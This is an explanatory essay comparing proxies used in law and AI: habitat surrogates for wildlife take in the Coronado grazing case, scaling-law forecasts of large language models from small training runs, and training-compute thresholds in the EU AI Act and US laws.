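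The third requirement, which the Ninth Circuit stated in a 2007 case, is that a surrogate must work as a numerical limit would, by setting a trigger that sends the agencies back to consultation. A description of good habitat is not enough, because someone has to be able to tell when the project has gone too far.

### The chub and the frog in Coronado National Forest

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona applied these requirements to cattle grazing. The Forest Service allows grazing on 177 allotments that cover 90% of the Coronado National Forest, about 1.5 million acres. In 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the grazing would not jeopardise three threatened species: the Sonora chub (a minnow), the Chiricahua leopard frog and the yellow-billed cuckoo. It expected the grazing to harm some chub and frogs, so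 it wrote take statements for both species.

The court upheld all three findings of no jeopardy. For the chub, the agency had pointed out that cattle could reach only 1.2 stream miles of habitat, only in winter, and that a decade of monitoring had shown light grazing there. The plaintiffs argued that the agency had ignored its own experts' warnings about climate change. The judge replied that the plaintiffs had not identified specific climate evidence that would change the conclusion, and that weighing the evidence was the agency's job.

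Both take statements failed. They used "measurable effects to habitat" as a surrogate for counting the animals, on the grounds that the animals are small, well camouflaged and hard to see in cloudy water. The plaintiffs challenged the causal link between the surrogate and take, and the standard for determining when the limit had been exceeded.

| Species | What would show that grazing had exceeded the limit | Why the court rejected it |
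|---|---|---|
| Sonora chub | Nobody inspects and repairs the fences around protected stretches on schedule, or cattle eat more forage than the pasture's limit in two of three checks | The measures track how well the grazing programme is run, and every chub in the open stretch could die without triggering a new consultation |
| Chiricahua leopard frog | One water body or 10% of them, whichever is greater, fails to meet habitat standards for two years in a row, and the failure is "directly attributable" to livestock | The statement does not explain who decides whether livestock are to blame, how they decide, or how much blame is enough |

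The agency had claimed a "linear relationship" between its habitat measures and harm to the chub, but gave no figures connected to the fish. A fence can be intact while cattle trample chub in the stretch outside it. Cattle can also seriously damage the stream even when they graze the pasture only moderately. The biological opinion had listed ways that cattle could harm the fish, including warmer water, fewer and shallower pools, and less cover. A limit on any of these would at least have been based on a measurement of the stream.

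A separate limit for construction work counted dead or dying fish of any species near the site, which is much closer to a direct measure, but it did not apply to everyday grazing. The cattlemen's association argued that the programme affects only a small share of the chub because most of the species' important habitat is in Mexico. The judge answered that this did not affect whether the limit could trigger a consultation. The argument might support the finding of no jeopardy, but the take statement serves a different purpose.

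The standards for the frog were better in one respect, because they covered features that frogs need. They required water with a salinity below 5 parts per thousand and a pH of at least 5.6, along with suitable plants and places to feed and bask. But the statement gave no way to tell why a pond had failed the standards. If one failed after two years of both drought and grazing, the Forest Service could blame the drought, and no one could use the statement to check. The court held that this left too much to the agencies' discretion. It asked for further arguments by mid-September on what should happen to the biological opinion.

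Less than a month after the ruling, the government narrowed what it counts as take. The National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* explains that regulations had for decades defined harm to include major changes to habitat that actually kill or injure wildlife. The wildlife agencies repealed that definition, effective 14 September 2026. Under memos issued to staff the same day, take of any kind requires an act purposefully directed at particular animals. On that reading, a cow accidentally crushing a chub is probably not take.

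The surrogate rule could therefore remain in the regulations but apply to far fewer projects. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* reports that the agencies will not have to re-evaluate existing take statements, and that seven lawsuits are challenging the change. Federal agencies must still assess whether a project would jeopardise a species, including through effects on its habitat, so habitat proxies will still matter in those assessments.

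### Reasonable choices and accurate proxies

Under both statutes, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and drew a rational connection between the facts and its decision. Judges defer most to agencies on technical questions, including the choice of a proxy. They do not require a calibration study, a minimum correlation or an estimate of the error.

A 2004 Ninth Circuit case about the northern spotted owl came closest to setting a statistical test. The court said that a habitat proxy needed a "high correlation" with the population but did not say how high. It approved the Fish and Wildlife Service's model because the agency had done more than multiply acres by owls. It had also considered the condition of the land, the owls' range and competition from other species, and had checked the results against field studies of owls. These are good reasons to call a method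 reasonable, but the owls kept declining even where the forest was still standing.

Critics raised this gap while the surrogate rule was still a proposal. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *New Article Takes Stock of Federal Agency Proposal to Use Surrogates* describes an article that argued the rule lacked essential details on how to choose and validate a surrogate. The article called for agencies to match the surrogate to the protected species through a structured process, using population data and past successes and failures elsewhere. The final rule requires an agency to describe a causal link, which is easier than measuring one.

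Courts have good reason not to demand proof that a proxy is accurate. Judges are not ecologists, and if they required proof, agencies could rarely use a proxy for animals that are hard to count, which are the ones that most need it. But this restraint makes a court's ruling, either way, weak evidence of whether a proxy works. The Fish and Wildlife Service might repair the frog statement by naming an official to decide when livestock are to blame and specifying how to decide. That would make the statement clearer without adding to what anyone knows about how pond conditions affect the number of frogs harmed.

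The law also has no equivalent of the confirmatory trial that a company must run after an accelerated drug approval. An agency has to report on its project's effects as the take statement specifies, but if the statement uses a surrogate, the report may just contain more measurements of the surrogate. New information about effects that the agencies had not considered can reopen a consultation. In the Coronado case, the plaintiffs sent the agencies photographs that they said showed excessive take, along with their own experts' surveys of damaged habitat. The agencies reviewed the material and declined to reopen the consultation, and the court found nothing unlawful in the refusal.

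## Small training runs as predictors of larger models

A company deciding whether to pay for a larger AI model can't test it, because the model doesn't exist yet. The company can instead train a series of much smaller models, plot how they improve as training compute grows, and extend the curve to the size it has in mind. This prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape at larger scales.

### The scaling law for prediction error

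In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 1/10 would have a loss of 2.30.

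As training compute *C* grows, loss tends to fall along a regular curve, called a *scaling law*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ.

- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a novel perfectly.
- *a* is the avoidable loss when *C* = 1.
- *b* determines how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a developer trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The second improvement (0.16) is 80% of the first (0.20), so the avoidable loss shrinks by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute. If *C* = 1 for the smallest run, these numbers give *a* = 1, *E* = 2 and *b* = 0.097. A run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest model has *C* = 1,000,000, and its forecast loss is 2 + 0.8⁶ = 2.26.

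Now suppose that chance had made the third loss 2.65. The ratio of the improvements would be 0.75, *E* would be 2.2, and the forecast would be 2.34. An error of 0.01 in one measurement would thus shift the forecast by 0.08. For a run only ten times larger than the third, the two forecasts would be 2.51 and 2.54.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real training runs. Laws fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. But independent fits gave widely different values of *E* when extended much further.

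They also explained why other researchers had found small models unreliable. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they saw no law. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate only with 256.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

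The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's final loss. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the forecast was very close to the actual result.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used a similar law for the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

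average of −ln(pass rate) = α · *C*⁻ᵏ.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, so it could not adjust them to fit the result. It sorted the test problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

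OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method only works on problems that each small model solves at least some of the time. A forecast was probably most needed for those problems. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

The GPT-4 Technical Report includes a case where the trend in earlier models was misleading. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

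### From prediction error to task success

Customers care more about a model's task performance than its loss. To forecast a task score, a developer can fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that converts loss into accuracy. Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the accuracy forecast, and the conversion has its own problems.

When a long task has *n* steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a *pⁿ* chance of success. The table shows how this chance changes if each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

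| Compute | Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

A developer who gave the two smallest models a hundred 50-step tasks each would probably see no successes, and so would have no trend to extend. Yet the largest model completes more than half. The developer could have predicted this from the accuracy per step, but only by scoring each step separately and assuming that steps fail independently. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, and one misunderstanding can spoil many steps, so this method is only a rough guide.

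A model's score on a multiple-choice test can also fall as it gets better at predicting the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the same wrong option 5%. The larger model has doubled the probability of the right answer, but it picks the wrong option because that option is now more likely.

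In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely models' results on individual questions followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. To forecast accuracy, a developer therefore also has to predict the probabilities the model will assign to the wrong answers.

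### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If so, a larger model could gain a dangerous ability without warning.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps result from how the tasks are scored. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. In the 50-step column above, for example, success rises sharply while accuracy per step improves steadily.

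Some jumps in performance remain even with smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues re-scored two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and another continuous measure (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). On both measures, performance began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

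The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two clusters, one with an ability and one without it, even as the average score rises gradually. In that case, a forecast of the average is not much help to a company that will pay for only one large run.

Forecasters need to predict the success rate that users will see, and this matters more to them than whether a jump is "real." A smooth measure helps only if they can convert it back into that rate. Wei and colleagues were right that there is no trend to extrapolate when small models all score zero, but forecasters can sometimes learn from small models in other ways.

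### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Accuracy followed a simple curve against loss in 18 tasks (39%). In the rest, accuracy either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

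Small choices in the set-up could reverse a conclusion. When researchers compared models with the same loss on web text, those trained on the RedPajama text collection did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than those trained on another collection, C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose and then fell in one laboratory's models but followed a clean curve in another's.

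The 39% comes from one collection of models and one family of simple curves, so it is not a general success rate. More flexible methods may do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network relies partly on the accuracy a model has shown so far, so it is more useful during a training run than before one.

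van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled the problem of small models that score near zero. They gave each model varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, and found that extra help raised scores in much the same way as extra compute. Suppose that revealing another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling the compute. A small model that sees half the solution then performs about as well as a model with 3⁵ = 243 times the compute and no help. The researchers fitted one curve to all the results and used it to forecast scores with no help.

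In the main test, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, which solved 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the prediction came within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

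The results are impressive, but the large models already existed, so the researchers, unlike OpenAI, were not forecasting an unknown outcome. The main test also needed several training runs for most model sizes. Using only the original run at each size raised the mean error from 3.3 points to 10.2, averaged over forecasts from different sets of small models. Because the hints come from worked solutions, the method cannot forecast success on problems that nobody has solved.

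### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often want to know only which of two options will do better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can identify the best training data for larger ones. They prepared 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources and filtering, and trained models of 14 sizes on each from three random starting points, making 1,050 models in all. They then tried to predict the ranking of the recipes at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

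Ranking training recipes by the performance of 150-million-parameter models identified the better recipe for larger models in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 were ranked incorrectly. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws across several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size.

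A ranking of training recipes can hold for both small and large models even if the small models score lower on every recipe. The ranking fails if one recipe is better for small models and another for large ones, or if the gap between two recipes is smaller than the noise between training runs. Retraining the same 1-billion-parameter model could shift its accuracy by around 2 points.

Reliability also varied by task. Small models ranked the recipes well on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they were hardly better than chance until they used close to the full compute. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the right answer helped on several benchmarks. It raised the share of correct choices from near chance to about 80% on two coding tests, but didn't help on two maths tests.

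Magnusson and colleagues had good reason to rank recipes by task results rather than loss, which is a poor guide when the training data changes. In their 2026 paper on small runs, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with different designs but equal loss have similar abilities only if they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two model designs but not two datasets.

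### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns a reward. This can make pretraining loss a less reliable predictor of the finished model's abilities.

Researchers have found separate scaling laws for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling to models' rewards on unseen tasks of the same kind as their training tasks. Curves fitted early in training closely matched the final results. But the ceiling differed between training methods, so a method that performs better than another early in training may perform worse by the end.

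Forecasts were less reliable for other kinds of task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Results on maths benchmarks followed the forecasts, while those on coding and planning were more erratic. The study compared a curve that keeps rising with one that levels off. The two separated only after step 200, so someone forecasting at that point would have had little basis for choosing between them. Performance kept rising in the run trained on maths alone but levelled off in the run trained on maths and code.

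*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its scaling laws with 10 to 100 times more compute than it had used to fit them. The forecasts were accurate, but in the computer game Craftax no single law described the best achievable results throughout training. The study argues against expecting a scaling law for every reinforcement-learning task.

### Forecasts from published models

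Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 published models from 21 families instead. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so plotting all their results against compute gives a messy picture. The researchers first condensed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers, *S*, which captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted two relations:

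*S* = θ · log(*C*) + ν,  logit(error on the new task) = β · *S* + α.

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while α and β are the same for all of them. When the logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), follows a straight line, *x* follows an S-shaped curve.

In their standard test, the researchers fitted the law to the 47 models that had used the least compute and predicted the results of the other 30. Several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth curves. The forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. In May 2024 they published their formulas, which also worked for 20 models released over the next few months. The researchers also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks, but each test had at most a few held-out models.

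The second relation requires the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so by itself it only predicts one test result from others. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first estimate *S* from the planned compute, but a new model family's efficiency may be unknown. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the most important of the three numbers mostly reflects model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately.

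### What developers can forecast, and how far ahead

Pretraining loss is the most predictable of these targets. OpenAI forecast it across a 10,000-fold increase in compute with a consistent training method, although the published small-model experiments support extrapolating only to models about eight times larger. Small runs rank training datasets correctly about four times in five across a roughly 50-fold increase in compute, and across a far larger increase on some benchmarks, but the evidence covers only models with up to 1 billion parameters.

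Forecasts of individual abilities on HumanEval and GSM8K have worked across a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. In both cases, the small models sometimes succeeded, either unaided or with hints. If every small model fails completely, that is weak evidence that the large one will fail too, so a developer worried about a dangerous ability should plan to test the large model repeatedly during training.

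## Training compute as a measure of what a model can do

A scaling law predicts how one developer's models will improve if the developer keeps its methods the same. Lawmakers use training compute more broadly, to identify which models from any developer might be capable enough to need oversight. Developers differ in their data, designs and training methods, so a large training run at one company can produce a weaker model than a smaller run at another.

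### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company needs to know before it trains a model whether a law will apply, and a benchmark score comes too late for that. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best measure now available for a first check, because a developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

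Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so 5,300 of them would take about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check a developer's figure without seeing the model or its data.

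Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might be able to lower its score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting compute alone would give it a weaker model. Because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold also exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic price. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case.

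The main weakness of compute as a measure is that several steps separate it from the risks lawmakers worry about. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The correlation can weaken at each step, as in the proxy-on-proxy method for wildlife, so three correlations of 0.8 could leave one of only 0.51 between compute and risk. They accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

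### Thresholds in the EU and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

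Under Article 52, a developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of some specific characteristic. The Commission then decides. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the presumption covers only the model's capabilities, and that the model must also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

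The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes this for ESM3, a protein-design model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. If the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can change it by delegated act, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes is quicker than passing a new law. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

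American lawmakers have preferred a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature combined the threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use 10²⁶. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

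Training compute works better as a legal trigger than the habitat measures in the Coronado grazing case because everyone can tell what would exceed the threshold. However, a clear threshold does not show that the models above it are the capable ones.

### How much of the difference between models compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

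logit(score) = constant + *b* · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures one company's lasting advantage. The remainder is whatever makes a single model better or worse than expected from its date, developer and compute.

The estimate of *b* was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 and would be expected to raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. In the full set, the developer effect accounted for another 14% and shared progress for less than 10%, which left almost half of the variation to differences between individual models.

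The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, is much higher. Mertens and colleagues got it by taking the top-scoring model of a period, adding up its fitted effects and calculating compute's share of the total. That share rose from 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. This is good evidence about why the record score rose, but a regulator has to tell capable models from less capable ones, and the 32% and 45% are more informative for that.

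Compute was also a weaker predictor of performance among larger models, the ones legal thresholds are meant for. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.0 in the lower half and by 1.6 in the upper half.

Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. So a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match another from the same company trained with 4 × 10²⁵, but only the second would cross the EU's threshold.

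The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute looks too high. OpenAI has not published the number, so Mertens and colleagues used a third-party estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have cost $2.8 billion at Heim and Koessler's prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million spent on the Grok 4 model (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). At the same prices, a $500 million run would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The main conclusion still holds with this lower figure, because with the same *b*, compute would account for 2.3 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The qualitative results also held when the researchers removed every estimate from the source of the original GPT-4.5 figure.

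A more serious limit is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, because its data did not include the compute used to generate that working. Reasoning models have set all the highest scores since late 2024.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It had previously used about 100 times more compute for each new generation, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 (90% interval: 134.9 to 139.4). The 12-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4, which came out two years earlier.

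Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI changed where it spent its compute. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on the training that follows it. From September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made the later stage much more productive, and Epoch estimates that a developer could then get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

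OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, when competitors' models were already better at coding.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because both started from the same pretrained model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained further with reinforcement learning, scores 139.7. This is about two points above GPT-4.5, although the intervals for R1 and GPT-4.5 overlap.

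Training compute ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which was the wrong order. Whether a compute threshold would also have failed to identify the capable models depends on where it was set. Epoch reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4 probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while one of 10²⁶ might have covered only GPT-4.5.

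The order also depends on what counts as training. Epoch compares only each model's final training run. But it thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more compute and rarely more than 14%. That reason no longer holds. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch did not expect the pace to last. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, which now looks like the better rule.

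### How the meaning of a fixed threshold changes

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once took *C*₀ will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. For a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start:

| Years later | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 6× a year |
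|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years, training a model as capable as the first ones to cross the compute threshold would take 1/27 of the threshold compute at the slower rate and 1/216 at the faster one. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $7 million training run to about $100,000 after three years at the slower rate and $12,000 at the faster one.

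Nobody knows well how fast shared progress makes compute more effective. Mertens and colleagues found that it made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain works out at roughly 3.5× a year. But they estimate that the entire gain came between the first and second periods. Among the major developers alone, the gain was only 2.2-fold and could have been due to chance.

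The rate of efficiency improvement may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or 2.7× a year. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, it finds that the gain could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.35× a year. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that most language models now use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute, but its earlier models cover too narrow a range of compute to show whether the rate depends on scale. The columns for 3× and 6× are best read as two scenarios.

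Some of the largest reductions in training compute depend on what the researchers counted. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the least training compute that any major developer's model used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters that it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that larger model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan UL2 took, so the 50-fold reduction applies only to someone who already has the larger model.

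### Compute that the thresholds leave out

Minitron is an example of *distillation*, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The EU's broad definition of training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a student's total can still fall well below the EU's threshold. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a teacher with 500 billion parameters uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. The total is about a tenth of the threshold, and it excludes the teacher's own training, even if that took 10²⁶ FLOP.

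Counting the teacher's training too would create the opposite problem, because every small model that learned from a large one would exceed the threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian policy report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest basing the decision on the rule's purpose. If a rule requires paperwork, a developer of several similar models could complete it for just one, but a rule meant to prevent a particular harmful use may have to cover distilled models too.

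The thresholds also leave out inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers. It can make a large difference to performance, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores at low and maximum reasoning effort show. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

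Arnold and Bernardo reply that for any fixed amount of inference compute, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute would then be a reasonable way to compare models that use the same amount of inference compute. It would not show what a model below the threshold can do when a user devotes a lot of inference compute to each answer.

Finally, outsiders often don't know the training compute. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, Epoch AI could estimate only that it was between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or between a tenth of the EU's threshold and ten times the threshold. Epoch AI derived its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores, so using that figure to study how well compute predicts scores would be circular.

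Regulators can demand the training compute figure from the developer, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the regimes has an independent technical way to verify it. Cloud companies could carry out the checks that Heim and Koessler describe, but these checks are not yet part of the laws. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk lying to the government about it. That is probably right for the largest developers. It is less reassuring for a company just above the threshold, which could take its model out of scope by counting compute differently, without an outright lie.

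### Hooker's objections and the case for a filter

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, she doubts that training compute tracks risk and warns that a threshold may quickly become obsolete.

The clearest evidence for her side is that some small models outperform larger ones. On Epoch's index, Meta's Llama 3-8B, from April 2024, scores 116.3, while Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, scores 111.7. The intervals around these scores overlap, so the two models may be equally capable, but even that would count against a rule based on size. Compute is a better guide than parameter count here. Meta trained its small model on far more text, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute as Llama.

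Heim and Koessler don't claim that the relationship is tight. They argue that a threshold should only be an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safety measures a developer must take. They accept a few precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft during training, provided the developer can drop those that turn out to be unnecessary. They point to similar filters, such as the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks. Pistillo and colleagues also treat a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny.

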